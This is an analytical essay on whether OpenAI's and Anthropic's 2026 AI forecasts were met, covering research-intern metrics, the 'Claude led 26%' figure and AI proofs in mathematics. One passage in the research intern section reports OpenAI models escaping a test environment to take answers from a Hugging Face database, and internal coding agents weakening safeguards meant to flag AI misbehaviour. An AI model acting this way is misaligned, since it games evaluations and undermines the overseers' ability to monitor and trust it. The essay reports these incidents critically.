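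The title "researcher" is ambiguous in a different way, because it covers both carrying out research and deciding what to research. OpenAI used the word even more broadly in its September measurements, counting every member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An automated researcher could match some of these people but be unable to replace others.

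Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, though some decisions are hard to classify. In one experiment, the company compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude improved rapidly at choosing the next step, but a researcher had already chosen the project. Deciding that the team should work on data filtering is much harder than deciding to rerun a noisy comparison.

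Employers may be starting to divide jobs in the same way. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions had become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. If AI does more of the work junior staff used to do, "intern-level" will become harder to interpret, because there will be fewer human juniors to compare the AI with.

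### What it means that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February.

"Led" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Anthropic's levels correspond to the scale that Epoch AI uses to rate how far AI has automated a task:

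| Level | How AI and people share the task |
|---|---|
| 0. Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1. Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking something up |
| 2. Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3. Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
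| 4. Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5. Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) adds that more than 90% of tasks were at level 3 or higher, so most of the work was at level 3. The newspaper ABC Color wrongly described Claude as doing 26% of the work, when Claude was doing large parts of nearly all of it.

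Leading a task is also different from leading the research. Claude could lead the task of writing the data filter without any say in whether the team should test filters. People at Anthropic could have made every important decision about research direction in August, and the figure could still have been 26%. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the step from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. That description would fit a task of choosing a direction, but not the task of writing the filter.

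The scale alone can't distinguish between OpenAI's two milestones, because they also differ in the size of the task. An intern that completes a three-day experiment while a researcher watches could be at level 4, and so could an automated researcher that runs a year-long project under supervision.

Anthropic's own models rated the work. A model can rate far more tasks than a staff survey can cover, and METR had found that the company's February survey of 16 people provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and wording. But a model from the same family as the one doing the work may share its blind spots. Levels 3 and 4 are also hard to tell apart. If a researcher corrects the filter code twice, raters might disagree about whether that is close direction or supervision. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as "quite subjective".

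The rise since February is better evidence than the 26% itself, because if the ratings were equally lenient in both months, leniency can't explain why the share grew so much. This assumes that the same model rated both months using the same instructions, and that the kind of work stayed roughly the same.

The kind of work probably changed. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected in a comment that measuring the fraction of work done by AI ignores how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people lead 100 tasks in February. In August they still lead the same 100, but Claude leads 35 extra experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share is now 26%, although it has not taken over any of the tasks people led. The extra experiments might be valuable, or people might have been right to skip them.

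The figure also does not show how well Claude did the work. As EconoTimes points out, the ratings describe Claude's role and do not compare its performance with a human researcher's. Separately, Epoch AI found in November that none of the six models it tested on its staff's real work met its standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities.

The share of work that AI leads does not measure speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that in August Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR later estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year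 earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first is a comparison with working without AI and the second is a comparison with the previous year. Neither could be worked out from the 26%, because help at level 3 on the slowest part of a project could save more time than leading several quicker tasks.

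## Was the research intern goal met?

OpenAI probably had a research intern by its own September 2026 definition, although its evidence is much better for tasks that take a person a few hours than for tasks that take a few days. It did not show that it had the "autonomous" intern it had planned in March. Agents were probably speeding up its research, as it had promised in October 2025, but it is hard to tell by how much. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether the intern runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

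Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's 6 September post announcing the result. The company calls its measurements preliminary and warns that they miss some agent use because its tools change quickly. Its 18 November follow-up helps because it includes success rates for tasks that agents completed without help.

### How much researchers used agents

OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. At eight hours per workday, that is 24.8 hours of running time, or about one agent running round the clock for each researcher at work that day. Over a five-day week, it comes to 124 hours, about three-quarters of the 168 hours in a week.

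Running time doesn't measure output. An agent that watches a training run for 20 hours and reports any problems uses 2.5 agent-workdays, but a researcher could do much the same job by checking the run for three minutes every hour, or one hour in total. Another agent might need only half an hour, a sixteenth of an agent-workday, to write code that would take a person four hours. Together the two agents use about 2.6 agent-workdays to do five hours of human work, and nearly all of the running time comes from the agent that did less. Running time also includes the time agents spend on failed attempts.

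Running time also doesn't show how many people the agents could replace, because researchers may give them jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. Someone has to set up each job and check the result, so a researcher who runs more agents may have more of this work.

OpenAI also valued its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median was $0 in the first week of January, according to *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (박, 2026), a Korean guide to the post. These figures cover OpenAI's whole research organisation, including managers.

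The top tenth of researchers used agents at least 11 times as much as the median researcher, so heavy users probably account for much of the average of 3.1. The typical researcher may have had far less than one agent running round the clock.

All these figures rose sharply in the autumn, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) report.

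| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Average running time per researcher | 3.1 agent-workdays | 5.7 agent-workdays |
| Daily use, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The researchers weren't necessarily getting four times as much done. EconoTimes adds that OpenAI lists several possible reasons for the increase in value, including a switch to more expensive models and changes in how the models behave. A model that thinks longer before doing the same job would raise the figure.

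### What the agents did

OpenAI sorted the text that agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D to find out what researchers used agents for. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, agents were producing more in every category, and their output had grown notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text.

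This is roughly what one would expect of an intern. But measuring planning by its share of text may understate how much of it agents do, because important decisions can be very short. An agent might write 5,000 lines of code to test an idea and then recommend dropping it in one sentence.

Some of OpenAI's best evidence is that its researchers have been asking colleagues for less technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined on one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Researchers were apparently getting good enough answers from agents instead. This is more informative than a count of the hours agents ran because it shows agents doing work that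 people used to do, although many of these problems would not have taken a person days to fix.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as Codex use increased, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. With twice as many chips, researchers could run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents.

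August was also an unusual month, because researchers moved much of their computing power to other models after OpenAI restricted work on Astra. If they replaced a few large experiments with many small ones, the number of experiments would have gone up even if they learned no more than before.

### How often the agents succeeded

The September definition describes what the system can do, so success rates matter more than running time or spending. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But agents still needed a lot of steering, with at least one intervention in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

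The classifier can make mistakes, and the task lengths are estimates. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the results a lot. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 67% (40 out of 60), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. This problem is probably worse for long research tasks, where it is harder to tell whether the result is right.

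OpenAI also left points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users off its chart of success rates. This sensibly avoids noisy estimates, but researchers presumably hand over fewer long tasks than short ones, so points for long tasks are more likely to be missing. The longest tasks OpenAI discusses in the text of the post take four to eight hours, and the text gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days.

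The November figures are clearer. EconoTimes reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI had updated its method, so these figures are not directly comparable with September's. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. If they had learned to assign tasks that agents are good at, success rates would have risen even without better agents.

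The two October figures can be used to make a rough estimate for longer tasks. If typical tasks in the two groups take three hours and six hours, the odds of success without help were 46 to 54 (0.85) at three hours and 35 to 65 (0.54) at six, so doubling the length reduced the odds by about 37%. A three-day task takes 24 working hours, which is two doublings from six. If the odds kept falling at the same rate, they would be about 0.21 at 24 hours, or an 18% chance of success. The same calculation for March gives about 4%.

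Extrapolating from two points suggests that by October agents could finish some three-day tasks alone but would fail or need help with most. With so few points, the estimate could easily be far off, especially since researchers choose which long tasks to hand over.

Success also depended on the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Both kinds of task can be well defined, so OpenAI's phrase "well-defined research tasks" includes work that agents usually complete without help and work that they usually don't.

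Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the other 75% of the inference tasks as failures, but some may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

### The September definition: probably met

OpenAI's definition is not very demanding. A system that "can carry out" a task does not have to succeed every time, and "under human direction" allows a researcher to correct it along the way. There is good evidence that agents met this standard on tasks of up to a working day. They completed a substantial share of these tasks alone, and the September data show more successes with help than without it. If that was also true in March, when agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, they completed more than 26% in total.

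The evidence for tasks that take a few days is thinner. GPT-6 Astra fixed about four-fifths of the bugs in OpenAI's debugging test, some of which had taken researchers days, but a bug is a particularly well-defined problem. The extrapolation above also suggests that agents could sometimes complete three days of work, and they would do so more often with a person correcting them.

METR's task horizons can't show whether the goal was met, because they become unreliable above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that in January 2026 METR went from 14 to 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, which is still a small set.

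Even a model at the 16-hour limit would not be a dependable intern. If its success rate fell with task length at the rate used in the earlier example (a *β* of 1), it would have a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task (three working days) and would reach 80% only on tasks of four hours or less. A model would need a 50% horizon of 96 hours to succeed on 80% of 24-hour tasks.

Horizons also tend to overstate how well AI does in a laboratory's daily work. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. Almost a year later, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, even though they presumably used much newer models.

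Part of the explanation is that researchers, unlike METR, often give agents work from the middle of a messy project. Researchers may also step in on tasks that an agent would eventually have completed alone, and OpenAI's figure for unaided success leaves those tasks out. A model's horizon is therefore not the length of research task that a company can safely delegate to it.

A newer test, called a shadow evaluation, comes closer to research that takes several days. The testers give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. In a trial with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but struggled with other parts of the research.

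Two papers are a tiny sample, but the result fits OpenAI's definition quite well. An open-ended question is harder than anything the definition requires of an intern, and engineering is usually the part a researcher can specify in advance.

The agents also may not always have worked "under human direction". 박 writes that in July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and took the answers from a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

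These incidents don't show that agents usually ignore instructions, and OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls after the July incident. But a success rate doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its limits. An agent that steals an answer can appear to have solved the problem, even though most employers would dismiss a human intern for doing the same.

### The autonomous intern: not shown

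OpenAI's evidence does not support the description Heaven reported in March, "an autonomous AI research intern". More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed someone to step in. Tasks of this length are also shorter than the "few days" of work Pachocki had in mind. If the rate of unaided success on them rose steadily from 13% in March to 35% in October, it was around 30% when OpenAI announced that it had met the goal.

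At DevDay, Patwardhan gave a figure of more than a third of day-long tasks with no human help. This is close to the 35% for October, so "day-long" may refer to the four-to-eight-hour group. If so, many of those tasks would take a person less than a full day.

On a weaker reading of the March wording, the intern only had to handle a few specific research problems alone. Agents could monitor training runs without help about four times out of five. But monitoring a run is closer to a technician's job than to solving a research problem, and a system that does it well would be a disappointing result for a goal OpenAI called a research intern.

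OpenAI's measure of autonomy is also quite strict, since even a ten-second answer to a question disqualifies a task. A human intern who finished a third of day-long tasks without any input from anyone would seem very independent.

### Faster research: probably, by an unknown amount

The original goal was for interns to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". In September, OpenAI relied on its staff's impression that this was happening and on counts of code and experiments consistent with it.

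Impressions are weak evidence because, as METR noted in its review of Anthropic's staff survey, well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. People notice the time they save writing code more easily than the time they later spend debugging it.

For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. This implies that six people with agents can do at least as much as ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The median researcher would have given up 30% of their computing power instead.

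This is a clever question because it makes people compare agents with colleagues they value. But the choice was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they actually had to give up colleagues.

OpenAI's interviews give a more mixed picture. Staff complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgement. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model released just before the September announcement, they credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents were mainly helping people carry out their ideas faster in September and had begun to contribute their own ideas by November.

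The best outside evidence is about a different company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the performance of released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

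METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI assistance contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the rate would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. AI would thus be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

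That number is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other labs. METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that had no AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

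Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, put Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code into several standard economic models (Kwa, 2026). All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. This estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the gain would be much smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

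Kwa's estimate is higher than the 1.6 above, but both could be right. A researcher might get twice as much done while the company's models improve less than twice as fast, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's finding consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying. METR did not examine OpenAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have similar tools and do similar work, so it would be surprising if agents made a large difference at one and none at the other.

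OpenAI therefore probably met the goal as originally worded, partly because the wording was loose. Even a gain at the low end of the estimates for Anthropic would be worthwhile for a company that spends billions of dollars on research.

### Hundreds of thousands of GPUs: not addressed

OpenAI's September post gives no GPU count to compare with the hundreds of thousands Altman had mentioned. It reports only percentage changes in the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

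The figures for running time suggest that the agents themselves may not need so many GPUs. A hypothetical research organisation of 2,000 people, at 3.1 agent-workdays each, would have about 2,000 agents running at any moment of a working day. Dividing 200,000 GPUs among them would give each agent 100, probably far more than it needs, since one group of chips can serve many agents at once. The total could be much closer to Altman's number if it included the chips that run the agents' experiments, but he did not explain what he was counting.

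This is the least important of the four wordings, because it describes how many chips the intern would use rather than its abilities. If OpenAI has built an equally capable intern with a tenth of the chips, it has done better than Altman forecast.

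## Can powerful AI and the discovery forecasts be called met or missed?

On the public evidence of early December 2026, no AI system has all six of the properties on Amodei's list. Anthropic's forecast hasn't failed, because the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and that period isn't over. OpenAI's forecast about scientific discoveries is easier to judge, because AI made far bigger discoveries in 2026 than OpenAI had predicted.

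### Powerful AI, one property at a time

| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Undecidable as worded | "Most relevant fields" sets no number |
| Interfaces | Not met | AI must beat the best people at everything they do through a computer |
| Independent work | Met for hours, undecidable for weeks | Amodei gave no success rate |
| Physical reach | Met | AI only has to be able to control existing equipment |
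| Copies and speed | Speed probably met, copies unknown | Outsiders don't know how many copies a company could run |
| Cooperation | Met for thousands of copies | Nobody has shown it for a million |

Mathematics is where AI has most clearly reached the intellect Amodei described. He gave proving unsolved theorems as an example, and AI systems have now proved several of the most famous ones. Programming is harder to judge. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but in October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. In biology, Anthropic's agents found an enzyme system in September, but a month later nobody knew what it did. Critics have no agreed test of whether a novel is "extremely good".

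Even with perfect evidence of an AI's ability in each field, people could disagree about whether the forecast was met. Amodei named five fields and ended the list with "etc." Three would be most of those five, but not most of a list that also included law, chemistry and history. It is also unclear whom the AI has to beat. A chemist with a Nobel Prize may know very little number theory, so an AI could outdo that one person in most fields fairly easily, but outdoing the best specialist in each field would be much harder.

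Skill with interfaces is the property of powerful AI that current models most clearly lack. It requires AI to beat the best people at every task done through an interface, so a single task where AI falls short is enough to show that the requirement isn't met. Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's real work, and none met its standard for an employee, let alone for the best employee in the world.

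Amodei wanted a system that could independently complete tasks taking "hours, days, or weeks", but he did not say whose time he meant. If powerful AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed, its one-week task would take a person between ten weeks and almost two years. It also matters that he did not give a success rate. If OpenAI's agents finish roughly 18% of three-day tasks alone, as its October figures suggest, they sometimes succeed but fall well short of what an employer would expect from a "smart employee".

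AI could already control laboratory equipment before Amodei wrote his list. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot, and the system planned and ran chemical reactions. Amodei did not require AI to do this well or often, so this property doesn't help much in deciding when powerful AI has arrived.

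The best public evidence on speed and cooperation comes from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, about 10,000 of its agents settled a famous question about these equations in 88 hours. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text averaging roughly three-quarters of a word). If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote an average of about 1,850 words a minute. That is about 30 times as fast as a person typing 60 words a minute, which is within Amodei's range.

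Ten thousand agents is only 1% of a million, but OpenAI may have been able to run more. The wording is clear enough in this case, and a company could work out in an afternoon how many copies of its model would fit on the computers that trained it. Outsiders would need figures that companies rarely publish.

Powerful AI requires all six properties, and it has not arrived because current AI fails the one on interfaces. But Anthropic's March 2025 announcement came with the easier list of four properties, which on interfaces only requires that AI can use a computer. By that list, we can't tell whether the forecast has been met, mainly because it is unclear how many disciplines count as "most".

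Unreleased models also make it harder to tell whether the forecast has been met. OpenAI described the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Anthropic could likewise have a system closer to powerful AI than anything outsiders can test. If powerful AI has not appeared by the end of March 2027, it would be fair to call the forecast wrong, although "early 2027" has no exact last day.

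### OpenAI's forecast of small discoveries

In the October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible that in 2026 we start to see" models making "small discoveries". He expected "medium or maybe even larger discoveries" by 2028 and did not make a guess for 2030 or 2032.

Nine days later, OpenAI published a written version, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It now expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of systems that could make "more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond". OpenAI had become more confident about smaller discoveries. It had also loosened the later date, replacing the deadline "by 2028" with the open-ended "2028 and beyond".

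These are some of the results that followed in 2026:

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- On 8 September, OpenAI announced its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. This was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.
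- On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with hundreds of other papers. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, found the construction in the proof completely new.
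- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. If all the zeros that matter lie on one line, as they turn out to, mathematicians can predict very precisely how many primes there are up to a given size.

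OpenAI's forecast for 2026 therefore came true, but it was a serious underestimate. The forecast for 2028 has also come true, more than a year before 2028 begins, because proving the Riemann hypothesis is at least a "medium" discovery on any sensible scale. Other forecasters were cautious too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution in about 2035, though some had probably not updated their predictions for a while.

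OpenAI never gave a scale for the size of discoveries, so we can't say exactly how far off it was. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Without a scale, it is unclear whether that was a small discovery or a medium one. The jump was huge compared with the few percentage points mathematicians had gained over decades, but the result was obsolete by the end of November, since the Riemann hypothesis makes the share 100%.

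Results that sound alike can also differ in size. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (Tao, 2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any such force, which Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released on 20 November. Mathematicians can explain why blowup is harder to prove without the force, but OpenAI's terms "small", "medium" and "larger" give no way to record the difference. The significance ratings that Google DeepMind's researchers proposed for Aletheia's results would have been a better basis for the forecast.

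### Certain results, disputed independence

Altman's forecast that models would make discoveries raises the question of how much people can help before a discovery no longer counts as the model's. People can still disagree about that when a proof is certainly correct.

The Riemann proof is about as certain as mathematics gets. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several separately written programs had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had also confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

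In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, ran his own checks and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of his programs checked 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors.

None of this can show who had the ideas. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that he had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he "guided us to the right situation" for applying them to the real problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and credits it with dozens of surprising steps, including the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument.

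Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have produced the proof without "extensive human guidance". Konstantin Kakaes similarly writes in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide.

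In August, Claude reached 67.2% with guidance from Jarred Sumner, a software engineer. The Claude paper on the zeros credits the argument to the model, but notes that Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation". Claude later proved the whole hypothesis with guidance from Alpöge, a number theorist. This suggests that expertise mattered, but it is weak evidence because Alpöge may have used a better model and could build on newer work. His timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

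The Navier–Stokes case raises two questions about independence. The first is how much OpenAI's staff directed the agents during those 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the 10,000 agents as "autonomous" but also as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Choosing which ideas to pass on takes judgement, which could have affected the result a lot or hardly at all.

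The origin of the approach is also in question. OpenAI began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that news of his work with Alpöge had reached OpenAI, which then finished it with a single prompt. OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck denied that the company had used the pair's prompts, model or proof. But Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, notes that OpenAI's method resembles the pair's, and that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach.

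Even on OpenAI's account, the agents had some outside help. If a company hears a rumour that somebody has solved a problem, it has reason to think the problem may be worth spending millions of dollars on. But if Buckmaster is right about the single prompt, the agents started with a borrowed method and then needed very little steering. So an AI can work without much steering but still rely on outside help, or the reverse.

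In biology, outsiders can be less sure of both the result and whether the AI reached it independently. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

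Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If that is true, the agents did not get the idea from Copenhagen, but only a full record of the instructions people gave, and when, could show how much Anthropic's own biologists steered them.

The names on a paper are little help in checking the discovery forecasts, because each company credits AI differently. According to Kakaes, OpenAI signs its mathematical results as "OpenAI", Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write a declaration on AI and authorship, told Kakaes that authorship used to combine several things, such as having the idea, writing the text and taking responsibility for mistakes. An AI can do the first two, but somebody else has to take responsibility.

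### The Erdős claim that OpenAI withdrew

A correct proof also doesn't establish that the result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" only meant that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025) reported.

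This happened less than two weeks before Altman forecast small discoveries. At that point, it was reasonable to doubt that AI could do more than search the literature, which is useful but not discovery.

It is no longer a good guide to what AI can do. About seven months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Smithsonian magazine describes the disproof as a clever solution to an Erdős problem. Kakaes quotes Fields Medalist Tim Gowers, who said the model had used some "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but still thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

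The episode still shows that it can be hard to tell whether a small discovery is new. If somebody had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, every number theorist would know. But a minor result may go unnoticed in an old journal for decades, and Lean would accept a new proof of it without indicating that the result was already known. This makes OpenAI's modest forecast for 2026 harder to check than its bolder one for 2028.

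### What mathematics shows about other fields

Amodei listed mathematics as one field among several, and it may be the one that suits AI best. An agent working in Lean can test an argument without waiting for a person or an experiment, so it can fail thousands of times and keep trying. Marcus adds that Alpöge and Claude could draw on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Biology and business have no comparable library. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was amazing but led to little outside chess.

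Clark raised the same possibility in May, writing that mathematics and computer science might be "oddly amenable" to AI and turn out to be exceptions. The results since then are far more impressive than those he discussed, but most come from the same two fields, so they don't settle whether those fields are exceptions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, draws a more worrying conclusion in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. His view is a better guide than the comparison with Deep Blue, because Claude is a general model that also writes software, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Much of AI research produces a score, such as how fast a program runs. But AI research is only partly like mathematics, because a score on a small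 experiment does not always predict the result of a large training run, which may take months and cost a lot of money.

In the natural sciences, the delays are longer. OpenAI's agents took 105 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, 88 to solve it and 17 to write and check the Lean proof. Suppose a biologist needs five experiments, each building on the last, and the cells take two weeks to grow each time. Growing the cells alone takes 1,680 hours, even if an AI plans every experiment instantly. Amodei similarly points out that animal studies can take months and human trials often take years. Sometimes the data do not exist at all. He doubts that, without results from a bigger accelerator, a superintelligent physicist could do drastically better than today's particle physicists at choosing between theories.

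Amodei nevertheless expects intellect to matter a great deal in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists learned of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

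If he is right, slow experiments limit how quickly AI can change biology, so slow progress would not show that AI lacks a great biologist's intellect. But slow experiments also make that intellect much harder to detect. A model released in December 2026 could propose better experiments than any living biologist, and the results might not arrive until long after Anthropic's forecast window had ended.

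## Who decides, and how a milestone could be written so that it can be checked

OpenAI alone decided that it had met its research intern goal. It could do the same in March 2028, when its automated researcher is due, and much more may depend on that decision.

### The argument over self-grading

In Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), Andru Edwards thinks OpenAI's figures are probably accurate, but he compares the announcement to a company grading its own homework and points out that nobody outside OpenAI can check the work.

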